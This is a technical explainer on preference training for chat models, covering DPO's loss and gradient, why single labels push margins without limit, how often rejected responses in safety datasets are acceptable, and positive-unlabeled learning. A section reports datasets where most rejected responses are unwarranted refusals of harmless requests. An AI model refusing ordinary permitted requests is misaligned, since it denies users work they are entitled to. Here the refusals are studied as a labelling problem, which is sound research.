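# Why a rejected response in a preference pair need not be a bad one

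## What a preference pair records and how training uses the rejected response

Preference training comes late in the making of a chat model, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate good answers. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt. A person or another model has picked the better response in each pair, and training makes that response more probable relative to the other. For example, the prompt might be "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" Answer A reads "100 °C (212 °F)." Answer B gives the same figure and adds that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, where the air pressure is lower. Both are correct, but the annotator picks A because it is shorter. The dataset entry then contains the prompt, A marked as chosen and B marked as rejected, with no indication that B was also a good answer.

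Such an entry is a preference pair: a prompt x, a chosen response y_w (w for "winner") and a rejected response y_l. Call a response acceptable if, judged by itself, it meets a stated standard, such as being safe, correct and helpful enough. The boiling-point entry is a both-good pair because both responses are acceptable. If both answers had given a wrong temperature and the annotator had picked the less wrong one, it would be a both-bad pair, recorded in the same way. The labels "chosen" and "rejected" can separate acceptable from unacceptable responses only in a mixed pair, which has one of each. Even then, the annotator may have rejected the acceptable response by misreading the question or clicking the wrong button.

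Pairs in which both responses are good, or both are bad, are easy to find in real data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) collected 2,000 pairs of high-quality responses and 2,000 pairs of low-quality ones from UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset of scored responses. In every pair, the chosen and rejected responses had the same score.

The entry also doesn't record how strongly the annotator felt. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) notes that a decisive answer and a forced answer from an undecided person become the same data point. The undecided person may have found the choice morally hard, or too trivial to bother with. Language models acting as judges also pick winners between responses they score almost equally. In the experiments of *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models scored responses one at a time on a 10-point scale.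 The average gap between the two responses to a question was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge's scores differed significantly between the two sides. Both judges still named winners when asked to pick, but on many questions with almost no gap in score, the winner changed when the experimenters asked again.

### What comparisons leave open

To learn from comparisons one needs a model of how they come about. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which has long served for ranking sports teams. It gives each response a hidden number, its reward r, and sets

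P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spelled out what this assumes about people. Each response has a fixed true reward. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two rewards and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators. On this reading, a 60% preference for A, the short answer, means that six people in ten would pick it and four would pick the long one, and none of them need be making a mistake.

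Adding a constant c to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, because (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B. If a response is acceptable when its reward is above zero, then rewards of 5 and 4 describe a pair of good responses, −5 and −6 a pair of bad ones, and 0.5 and −0.5 one of each. The model predicts a 73% preference in all three cases, so comparing the two responses cannot distinguish the cases, however many annotators do it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general result as a lemma that two reward functions produce the same preferences if they differ only by some function of the prompt. The constant can therefore be different for every prompt. Training on preferences supervises only the differences between rewards, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

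By convention, developers who train a separate reward model often shift its outputs so that they average zero. A reward of zero then means "average for this data", which may be well above or well below acceptable. Setting the line between good and bad requires information beyond the preference pairs.

### The DPO loss, term by term

The older way of training on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It first fits a reward function to the pairs, then adjusts the language model (the policy, π) to earn a high reward while staying close to a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model π_ref. A coefficient β sets the price of straying. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward function. It starts from the known solution to the RLHF problem,

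π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π(y) is the probability of response y to the prompt and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response, which nobody can do. But one can turn the equation around and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Z depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses and cancels in a Bradley-Terry comparison, which uses only the difference between their rewards. Using only the difference makes DPO computable, but it also means the comparison does not show whether either response is acceptable.

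The remaining term, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), is the implicit reward of a response. It is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable. The margin m is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(m).

The gradient takes two steps. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The derivative of m with respect to the policy's parameters is β[∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)], since the reference model is frozen and its terms drop out. Multiplying gives

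∇loss = −β σ(−m) · [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)].

Training moves against the gradient, so each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected response. One coefficient, βσ(−m), multiplies both terms. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is zero and the coefficient is β/2. When the margin reaches 3, the coefficient is only about 0.05β, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy still orders wrongly or only barely orders right. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

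The formula does not include the quality of the rejected response. At the same margin, answer B, which is correct, gets the same coefficient as an answer claiming that water boils at 50 °C. As *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes, the formula also leaves out the strength of the preference and uses only its direction.

The loss gives the two responses equal weight in terms of log-probabilities, but not plain probabilities. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that the ratio of the loss's slope for the chosen response's probability to its slope for the rejected one's is π(y_l)/π(y_w). If the rejected response is a tenth as probable as the chosen one, the loss is ten times as steep on the rejected side. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) concludes from a similar analysis that DPO lowers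 the rejected response's probability faster than it raises the chosen one's. Because both responses share the same network, the push on one also affects the other. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it likelihood displacement when the chosen response also becomes less probable while the loss keeps improving.

The margin measures change from the reference model since the start of training, so a positive margin does not mean that the policy now produces the chosen response more often than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response B ten times the probability of the chosen response A, and training cuts the ratio to two. The margin is β log 5, which is positive, but B is still more likely than A. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, call the set of such policies the undesirable solution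 space and warn that DPO can get stuck there, because the coefficient shrinks as the margin grows.

How much this matters depends on β and on how much likelier the rejected response is at the start. If β is 0.1 and the rejected response starts out ten times likelier than the chosen one, σ(−m) falls only from 0.5 to 0.44 by the time the two are equally likely. But two long responses can differ by 50 units of log-probability, and then σ(−m) is 0.007 at that point. Calling the result "undesirable" also assumes that the rejected response should end up less likely than the chosen one. In the boiling-point pair, a policy that still gives the longer answer more often than the shorter one does no harm.

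### How "rejected" comes to mean "bad"

Some training losses write the equation of "rejected" with "bad" into the formula. These are the pointwise losses, which label each response good or bad by itself. The plainest is the alignment part of a method called ASFT. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, proved that it equals

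−log π(y_w) − log(1 − π(y_l)),

with π here averaged over the length of the response. This is the standard loss for training a yes-or-no classifier, with the chosen response as a 1 and the rejected response as a 0. Its second term is smallest when the rejected response has no probability at all, whatever that response was up against. Answer B becomes an example of what never to write.

Other pointwise losses put the dividing line elsewhere. Cal-DPO, for instance, adds terms to the DPO loss that pull the chosen response to a fixed distance above its probability under the reference model, and the rejected response to the same distance below. This supplies the zero point that comparisons lack, but that point is a choice built into the loss, and "bad" now means only that training should make the response less likely than before. KTO and BCO, which use individual responses labelled good or bad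 instead of pairs, are also pointwise methods.

Pairwise losses such as DPO use only the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, so raising both scores by the same amount does not change the loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared four pairwise and four pointwise losses under one training protocol, tuning each of them. With Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, the pairwise losses reached win rates of 19.0% to 21.5% on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, while the pointwise losses reached 13.5% to 17.3%. None of the 70 ways to split the eight losses into two groups of four gives a larger gap. The difference nearly disappeared on an easy summarization task, and results were mixed with a smaller 3B model.

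The experiment doesn't show that this result comes from treating good responses as bad, because nobody varied or counted the acceptable responses on the rejected side. Gorbatovski and colleagues instead suggest that a model trained with a pointwise loss uses part of its capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt up or down, capacity that a pairwise loss leaves available for hard comparisons. They tested this explanation on a toy problem in which both responses to a prompt shared an artificial bias.

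A pairwise loss, then, contains no claim that the rejected response is bad. It picks up something close to one from the way people collect labels. To see how, ask many annotators about the boiling-point pair, and suppose that 60% prefer A. The average loss is

−0.6 log σ(m) − 0.4 log σ(−m).

Its derivative is σ(m) − 0.6, which is zero when m = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. *Mind the Gap* (2026) restates the standard result that the best margin for a preference of any strength η is log(η/(1 − η)). If the Bradley-Terry model holds, this margin equals the true difference in reward. With enough labels, DPO would then learn how much better A is and stop widening the margin.

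If one annotator is asked once and the label is "A", the loss is −log σ(m), where m is the margin. Its slope, −σ(−m), is always negative, so a larger margin always gives a lower loss.

| Margin m | Push on the margin from a single label for A | Net push when 60% of labels favor A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.39 |

The four annotators in ten who preferred B keep the margin from growing past 0.41, because beyond that point their labels lower it more than the others' labels raise it. In a dataset with one label per pair, no label opposes the first, so the push to widen the margin weakens but never reverses, and the margin can grow without limit. If the single annotator happened to be one of the four, it would grow in favor of B instead.

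The finite optimum still leaves B some probability, but it can be a large change from the reference model. With β at 0.1, a margin of 0.41 makes the odds of A against B 58 times what they were under the reference model. With β at 0.5, the same margin makes them 2.25 times what they were.

Statisticians knew about this problem long before language models. In a Bradley-Terry ranking, a competitor who wins every match gets an infinite score, according to *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021). The condition for finite scores goes back to Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives a version in which a chain of wins must lead from every competitor to every other. Rankings of whole chatbots easily meet this condition. Sun and colleagues cite a public arena where 130 models played an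 average of more than 26,000 matches each. In preference data for training, a response is typically compared with only one other response, once, so each pair is unconnected to the rest and its preferred response is undefeated.

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyzed DPO under the assumptions that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set each response's probability separately. They proved that, for any β above zero, every optimum drives the odds of chosen against rejected, relative to the reference model, to infinity. A policy reaches the optimum by giving every rejected response zero probability and every chosen one some positive probability, however small. Raising β is supposed to keep the policy near the reference model, but here it only slows the approach to the optimum.

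*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) had made the same point with a true preference of 80%, which can easily appear as 100% in a few labels. Three independent annotators would all choose the generally preferred response about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), so adding two labels per pair would often still leave the margin unbounded.

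*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in an idealized setting, a DPO update raises a response's probability if the policy underestimates how often that response wins its comparisons, and lowers it if the policy overestimates this. A response that usually loses can therefore still gain probability. For example, if 40% of people prefer answer B to answer A, B would gain probability under a policy whose margin implied that only 20% do. But if the pair has only one label, and B was rejected, B's observed win rate is zero. Any policy that gives B some chance of winning then overestimates that rate, so the update always lowers B's probability.

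In practice, the margin stays finite. Training runs are short, the coefficient shrinks, and a network that cannot distinguish two similar pairs has to fit the average of their labels, which partly limits the margin. In one experiment in *Mind the Gap*, standard DPO levelled off at a margin of about 1.70. The paper counts this as stalling, since its own variant reached 6.32 and a loss near zero. But a margin of 1.70 corresponds to an 85% preference, which is far too strong for a pair on which people split 60 to 40, so a lower loss is an improvement only when people's actual preference is as strong as the margin implies.

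The margin grows without limit because the logistic loss is combined with single labels, and other pairwise losses avoid this. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO, which replaces −log σ(m) with a squared distance to a fixed target. For a pair with one label, the target is a margin of one half. This keeps the gap finite, but the gap is the same whether annotators would split 60 to 40 or 99 to 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also suggest that RLHF has less of this problem in practice because developers regularize the separate reward model. The model therefore never reaches the infinite rewards that would best fit all-or-nothing labels, which keeps the policy trained on it from becoming as extreme.

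A rejected response can be good, yet training can still drive its probability toward zero. A pointwise loss does this explicitly, while DPO does it as a result of having a single label for each pair. Whether this does damage depends on what we can infer about a response from its losing a comparison, and on how lowering its probability affects the rest of the model's behavior.

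## How often the rejected response is acceptable

Counting the acceptable rejected responses requires judging each response by itself. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, did this for two public datasets that developers use in safety training, because they wanted pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled every response safe or unsafe under a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment.

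Among 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made at Peking University, 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe. Among 49,388 single-turn pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe. The researchers wanted pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, but only 16.0% of the first set and 8.0% of the second qualified.

Subtraction gives the shares of the other combinations. For example, the chosen response was safe in 17.8% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. The rejected response was unsafe in most of these, 16.0% of all pairs, so both responses were safe in the remaining 1.8%.

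| Judge's labels | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

In both datasets, Kumar and colleagues' own judge rarely labels only the rejected response as safe, although they describe the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as effectively inverted. The more common problem is that it labels both responses safe or both unsafe. SafeDPO, a DPO variant that Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) use as a baseline in *Suan*, swaps the labels when only the rejected response is safe and discards the pair when neither is. With this judge's labels, it would swap about three of every thousand PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and discard more than 800.

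A safe response isn't necessarily an acceptable one. This judge would rate an answer claiming that water boils at 50 °C as safe. If an acceptable response has to be safe, correct and helpful, the table gives only upper limits: at most 2.1% of the rejected PKU-SafeRLHF responses were acceptable, and at most 87.2% of the rejected HH-RLHF ones. If the judge is right, almost none of the rejected PKU-SafeRLHF responses were acceptable. The HH-RLHF limit is too high to show whether acceptable responses were rare or common among those rejected.

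The judge also makes mistakes, mostly by passing unsafe answers as safe. Two of the researchers labelled 200 model answers to harmful benchmark prompts without seeing the judge's verdicts. They found that 13 of the 100 answers it had passed as safe were unsafe, and that one of the 100 it had flagged as unsafe was safe. At those error rates, the 87.2% would drop to about 76%. The true correction is probably smaller, because many HH-RLHF prompts are ordinary requests, which give the judge fewer unsafe answers to miss.

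Changing the judge matters more. *SAFER* (2025) ran another classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, over all 161,000 pairs in HH-RLHF and kept only the 1,300 with a safe chosen response and a harmful rejected one. GPT-4o-mini found 3,969 such pairs in the single-turn part alone, about three times as many.

### What the annotators had to choose

The labels look strange as safety labels because the PKU-SafeRLHF annotators compared the two responses with each other, once for harmlessness and separately for helpfulness. *DOG-DPO* (2026) describes the usual way of turning this into DPO data, which is to make the response marked as safer the chosen one. When both responses are harmful, the chosen one is therefore harmful too. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asks how to hide a license plate in order to take free gas, and the chosen reply gives advice on where to hide it.

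The way the dataset was built made such pairs likely. According to *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts, with instructions to produce questions that break a safety guideline. The responses came from Alpaca models, which are Llama base models fine-tuned on 52,000 general instructions. A model that has learned to do little besides follow instructions will mostly follow harmful ones too.

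*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) explains that HH-RLHF has two parts, in which crowdworkers answered opposite questions. In one, they held open-ended conversations with a model and picked the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response to push the conversation further that way. Kumar and colleagues attribute the safe rejected responses to the helpfulness question. In their example, a user asks for a senator's home address, the chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected response is a polite refusal. Both are harmless as they stand, and a DPO update on the pair makes the refusal less likely.

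Asking about overall quality can cause the same problem. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which is about medical uses, points out that a response can win because it is clear, confident or well structured, even if it is less accurate or less safe than the rejected one.

Harmless prompts could account for much of the 87.2%, since two answers to a question about gardening are both likely to be safe. Kumar and colleagues do not report how many of their HH-RLHF prompts were benign. If benign prompts always got safe responses and made up half the total, 74% of the rejected responses to the other prompts would have to be safe to reach the overall figure. If they made up three quarters, 49% would have to be safe. If they made up 87.2%, every rejected response to a provocative prompt could have been unsafe. The figure is therefore good evidence that "rejected" does not mean "unsafe" in HH-RLHF as a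 whole, but weak evidence about how safe the rejected responses to dangerous requests were.

### The safety labels that PKU-SafeRLHF already had

PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators, working with an AI system, labelled each response safe or unsafe, so an outside judge isn't strictly necessary. We can use published numbers to roughly count the pairs by those labels.

*Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) used an earlier release with more than 300,000 pairs. It contained 51,166 mixed pairs, with one safe and one unsafe response, which is at most 17%. (These were the only pairs from the dataset that the researchers used to train their safety reward model, because adding the others made it worse.)

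The share of unsafe responses has to be inferred from other figures. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset's labels. On test data, it caught 94% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 7.65% of the safe ones, and 91% of its flags were correct. These three rates are consistent only if about 45% of the test answers were unsafe. Their results for another classifier, Llama Guard 2, imply the same share.

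If both shares hold for the current release, about 46% of its pairs are safe on both sides, 17% are mixed and 37% are unsafe on both sides. GPT-4o-mini's figures were 2%, 16% and 82%. The gap is very large, even for an estimate that combines two releases and a test set that may not be representative.

The most likely explanation is that Kumar and colleagues re-labelled a selected part of the dataset. They labelled 43,452 pairs, about half of the 83,400 in the current release according to *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025), and they don't say how they chose them. Removing the 46% of pairs that are safe on both sides would leave about 45,000, which is close to their total. Dropping those pairs would make sense if they were looking for unsafe rejected responses. This is a guess, but it fits with GPT-4o-mini finding only about 780 pairs that were safe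 on both sides, even though *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* took 9,733 entries from what it calls the dataset's benign set and treated them as absolutely safe.

Selection would not explain everything, since about 31% of the remaining pairs would be mixed by the dataset's own labels, twice the share the judge found. A stricter standard could account for the difference. *CourtGuard* (2026) re-examined PKU-SafeRLHF under a policy modelled on one from the industry consortium MLCommons, and found that labels changed mostly in borderline cases, where a response gave harm-related facts in a neutral tone. The dataset's annotators had judged whether the response neutralized the risk, while the test under the stricter policy was whether it could still help someone do harm.

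If the guess about selection is right, the 82.2% applies to the more harmful half of PKU-SafeRLHF. In that case, close to half of the rejected responses in the full dataset would be safe by the dataset's own labels, compared with 2.1% in the re-labelled part. The guess needs to be checked before anyone quotes the 82.2% for the full dataset.

### Equal scores and "both bad"

There is less evidence outside safety. GPT-4 scored the quality of the responses in UltraFeedback, and *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in about 17% of the pairs, the rejected response received roughly the same score as the chosen one.

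Nath and colleagues call a response "accepted" if it scores at least 7 out of 10. By that standard, the share of acceptable losers is the share of rejected responses that score at least 7, whatever their partners scored. The 17% figure doesn't measure this share or set a lower or upper limit on it. A pair scored 9 and 7 has an acceptable loser although the scores differ, and a pair scored 3 and 3 has none although they are equal. UltraFeedback contains many equal pairs with acceptable scores and many with scores below 7, including those collected for *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*.

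Raters can also indicate whether the responses are good enough, if the form lets them. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, has offered a "both are bad" button as well as one for a tie. A "both are bad" vote directly identifies a pair with two bad responses, which an ordinary preference cannot do. But a vote for A implies only that at least one response was good enough, presumably A, and doesn't show whether B was too. So even a full count of "both are bad" votes would not give the share of rejected responses that are acceptable among pairs with a winner, which are the pairs used in DPO training.

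### When the loser is a refusal

A safety judge usually rates a refusal as safe, even when the request was harmless. In some datasets, most rejected responses are such refusals. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, built preference labels that a reader can trace. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, answers simple questions about the prompt and each response, such as what the topic is, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions, and whether the response is a refusal. Eight fixed rules turn these answers into a verdict on each response, such as "helpful compliance" or "unjustified refusal", and a fixed ranking of the verdicts determines which response is preferred.

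They started with 481 pairs. Eleven were ties and five contained a response that no rule covered, which left 465:

| Number of pairs | What won | What lost |
|---|---|---|
| 373 | A helpful answer | A refusal without good reason |
| 90 | A refusal with good reason | A harmful answer |
| 2 | A partial answer | A refusal without good reason |

The rejected response is a refusal in 375 of the 465 pairs (81%). In the first pair of the dataset, for instance, the user asks for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers, and the rejected response declines to discuss legal advertising. Nearly all of these refusals would be acceptable if judged only for safety. But the rules also require a refusal to be warranted, and none of these meets that standard. Adding this requirement lowers the share of acceptable rejected responses from about four fifths to zero.

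The verdicts also depend on the labelling method. Lyu and Rahmani had the same Llama model judge the responses directly, choosing from the same list of verdicts but without the intermediate questions. In the 443 pairs where this produced a winner, it was the same response chosen under the rules in 350 and the other response in 93. Nearly every pair contains a refusal and an answer, so a reversal usually changes which of the two behaviors is labelled as the one to avoid. Models trained on the two sets of labels refused harmless requests at different rates.

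Neither set of labels is fully reliable. The rules label any substantive answer "harmful compliance" if the topic is sensitive and the user wants a method or steps, whether or not the answer is harmful. A safe alternative therefore gets the same label as a recipe for poison. The Llama model also identified requests for steps too often. On 182 prompts that human raters also labeled, it reported 43 such requests that the raters had not, and missed none that they had. Some of the 90 rejected responses labeled "harmful" may therefore be good answers.

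The 81% applies to the pairs in this study, not to safety data in general. A single model wrote all the candidate responses, under instructions to be direct, cautious or strongly restrictive, which produced many contrasts between answering and refusing. Lyu and Rahmani then kept only the prompts for which both labelling methods could produce a pair, and removed some of those to balance the two.

### How far the numbers carry

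The two re-labelled datasets gave nearly opposite results, mostly because they differ in the base rate p, the share of all sampled responses that are acceptable (here, safe). By GPT-4o-mini's labels, p was about 10% in the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and about 90% in the HH-RLHF pairs. If two responses are drawn independently and each has a 10% chance of being safe, 81% of pairs will be unsafe on both sides, 18% mixed and 1% safe on both sides. The labels gave 82%, 16% and 2%. At 90%, independent draws would give 81% safe on both sides, 18% mixed and 1% unsafe on both sides, while the labels gave 85%, 10% and 5%. Fewer mixed pairs than independent draws would produce are expected in HH-RLHF because it combines harmless and hostile requests, so two responses to the same prompt tend to be both safe or both unsafe.

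These percentages are poor guides to other datasets because they depend on the particular prompts, on responses from models that are now old, and on the judge's policy. A developer who samples pairs from a strong current model on everyday requests should expect a large share of the rejected responses to be acceptable, because the model usually answers such requests acceptably. On prompts chosen because the model usually fails them, the share could be close to zero. To find the share for a given dataset, a developer has to take a few hundred of its rejected responses and judge each on its own against the standard that the trained model has to meet.

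## What can be learned about good and bad from comparisons alone

Judging responses one by one takes extra work, so it would be useful to know how much we can learn without it. Medical records pose a similar problem. Bekker and Davis (2020) point out in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* that a record lists the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but usually not the ones the patient doesn't have. Someone without a diabetes diagnosis may be healthy, or may have diabetes but never have seen a doctor about it. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a classifier on this kind of data, where some cases are known positives and the rest are unlabeled and could be positive or negative.

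A rejected response is much like the patient without a diagnosis, and PU learning can handle such cases. But some chosen responses are bad, and handling those requires a more general method.

### Subtracting the positives

We can estimate how often a classifier passes bad responses without labeling any bad ones. Suppose 80% of all responses are acceptable, so the base rate p is 0.8. A pile of 1,000 unlabeled responses then contains about 800 good ones and 200 bad ones. A classifier passes 750 of them as good. On a separate set of responses known to be good, it passes 90%, so it has passed about 720 of the 800 good responses in the pile. The other 30 it passed must be bad, so it wrongly passes 30 of the 200 bad responses, or 15%.

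The calculation rests on the mixture equation,

f_all(y) = p · f_good(y) + (1 − p) · f_bad(y),

where each f gives the frequency of response y in that group. For training, let ℓ_good(y) be the classifier's loss on y if y is good, and ℓ_bad(y) its loss if y is bad. Write E for the average over a group. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, start from the identity

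(1 − p) · E_bad[ℓ_bad] = E_all[ℓ_bad] − p · E_good[ℓ_bad].

The left side is the part of the total loss that comes from bad responses. The right side uses only the unlabeled pile and the known positives. In the example, with one point of loss per error, the right side is 0.75 − 0.72 = 0.03, which is 15% of 0.2.

With a large network and limited data, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the network memorizes its training data, classifying every known positive as good and every unlabeled example as bad. The first term on the right is then 0 and the second is 0.8, so the estimated loss on bad responses is −0.8. A real loss can't be negative, but training keeps moving toward this solution because it lowers the total. Kiryo and colleagues replaced the right side with zero whenever it is negative. In their training algorithm, if the difference falls too low on a batch of data, the next step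 raises it. They tested this on handwritten digits, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled ones. Without the correction, the network's loss on new digits ended higher than that of an ordinary classifier trained on 100 positives and 50 negatives. With the correction, the loss ended lower than that of either the uncorrected network or the ordinary classifier.

The subtraction also assumes that the known positives are a random sample of all positives, an assumption Bekker and Davis call "selected completely at random". The example took the 90% from known good responses and applied it to the hidden ones. If the known responses were mostly obvious cases, the classifier might get only 80% of the hidden ones right. It would then have passed 640 good responses and 110 bad ones, so its true error on bad responses would be 55%, not 15%.

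If we knew each positive example's chance of being labeled, we could reweight the sample to correct for this. *PUe* (2026) notes that these chances are typically unknown and shows that estimates of them cannot be completely unbiased.

The unlabeled set has to represent the whole population. If the known positives were taken out of it, the share of positives in what remains is lower. With p at 0.8 and half the positives labelled, that share is 0.4/0.6, or 67%. *Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk, 2023) showed that the standard formula is then wrong in all but special cases. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked PU methods and found that those built for a full sample did much worse on the remaining examples unless adapted to them.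 Rejected responses are also what remains after the winners are removed, which matters for training losses that treat them as unlabeled.

### Both piles are mixtures

Preference data includes no set of responses known to be good. Suppose we have 1,000 pairs of independently drawn responses, again with p at 0.8, and an annotator who always picks the good response when only one of the two is good.

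| Type of pair | Pairs | Good responses among the chosen | Good responses among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| Mixed | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| Both bad | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 960 | 640 |

Suppose 80% of responses are good and the two responses in each pair are drawn independently. Even if the annotator never makes a mistake, 64% of the rejected responses will be good. In general, if a share p of all responses is good, the share among rejected responses is p², because an annotator who makes no mistakes rejects a good response only when the other one is also good.

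Annotator mistakes only modestly raise the share of good responses among the rejected. If the annotator picks the wrong response in 20% of the mixed pairs, another 64 good responses are rejected, and the share rises by 6.4 points to 70.4%. With a flip rate of ε on mixed pairs, the share is p² + 2p(1 − p)ε. Tossing a coin for every pair would give 80%, so a perfect annotator would lower the share by only 16 points compared with chance. Better annotators can't reduce the share much because it is high mainly due to most responses being good.

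On prompts that the model usually fails, the "chosen" label is more often misleading than the "rejected" one. At p = 0.2, 64% of pairs contain two unacceptable responses, so 64% of chosen responses are unacceptable even with a perfect annotator, while only 4% of rejected responses are acceptable. A 20% error rate again adds 6.4 percentage points to each figure.

In *Pointwise Binary Classification with Pairwise Confidence Comparisons*, Feng, Shu and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of data, where the learner is told only which member of each pair is more likely to be positive. They call the task pairwise-comparison classification. Their formulas give a different figure for the rejected pile at p = 0.8, 76%.

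The difference comes from the mixed pairs. Feng and colleagues imagine drawing two examples in a fixed order and keeping the pair only if the second isn't better than the first. They mention that one could swap a wrongly ordered pair, but their formula for the data counts the mixed pairs only once, which amounts to dropping the wrongly ordered half. That leaves 840 of the 1,000 pairs, and 640/840 is 76%. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses the same shares. In a preference dataset, though, the annotator sees both responses and marks the better one, whichever came first, so no pair is dropped for its order and 64% is the right figure.

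### Recovering an error rate from two mixed piles

A classifier can be trained on two unlabeled sets that both mix positives and negatives, if they contain different shares of positives. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, proved that two such sets allow an unbiased estimate of the classifier's loss, but a single unlabeled set doesn't. The estimate requires knowing both shares, as well as the share of positives in the population where the classifier will be used. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning is the special case in which one set contains only positives.

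To see why two piles suffice, write each as a mixture, using the shares for p = 0.8:

chosen = 0.96 good + 0.04 bad
rejected = 0.64 good + 0.36 bad

These are two equations with two unknowns. Solving them gives

good = 1.125 chosen − 0.125 rejected
bad = 3 rejected − 2 chosen.

Any average over the good or the bad responses is therefore a weighted difference of averages over the chosen and rejected piles. The total loss is 0.8 times the "good" loss on good responses plus 0.2 times the "bad" loss on bad ones. Substituting the weighted differences into this sum gives four weights. Feng and colleagues derived such weights for the case in which wrongly ordered pairs drop out. The weights below for swapped pairs are a new derivation, not a published result, and require only substituting the shares 1 − (1 − p)² and p² into Lu and colleagues' general formula.

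| Loss term | Swapped pairs | Swapped, p = 0.8 | Feng and colleagues, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response, "good" loss | (1 + p)/2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Chosen response, "bad" loss | −p/2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Rejected response, "bad" loss | 1 − p/2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Rejected response, "good" loss | −(1 − p)/2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The classifier from the earlier example provides a check. It passes 90% of good responses and 15% of bad ones, so its true error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 15% = 11%. It would pass 87% of the chosen pile and 63% of the rejected pile. Counting errors with the swapped weights gives

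0.9 × 0.13 − 0.4 × 0.87 + 0.6 × 0.63 − 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.11,

which is correct. Feng and colleagues' weights would give −0.01. They are right for the data that their formulas describe, but not for pairs that an annotator has put in order.

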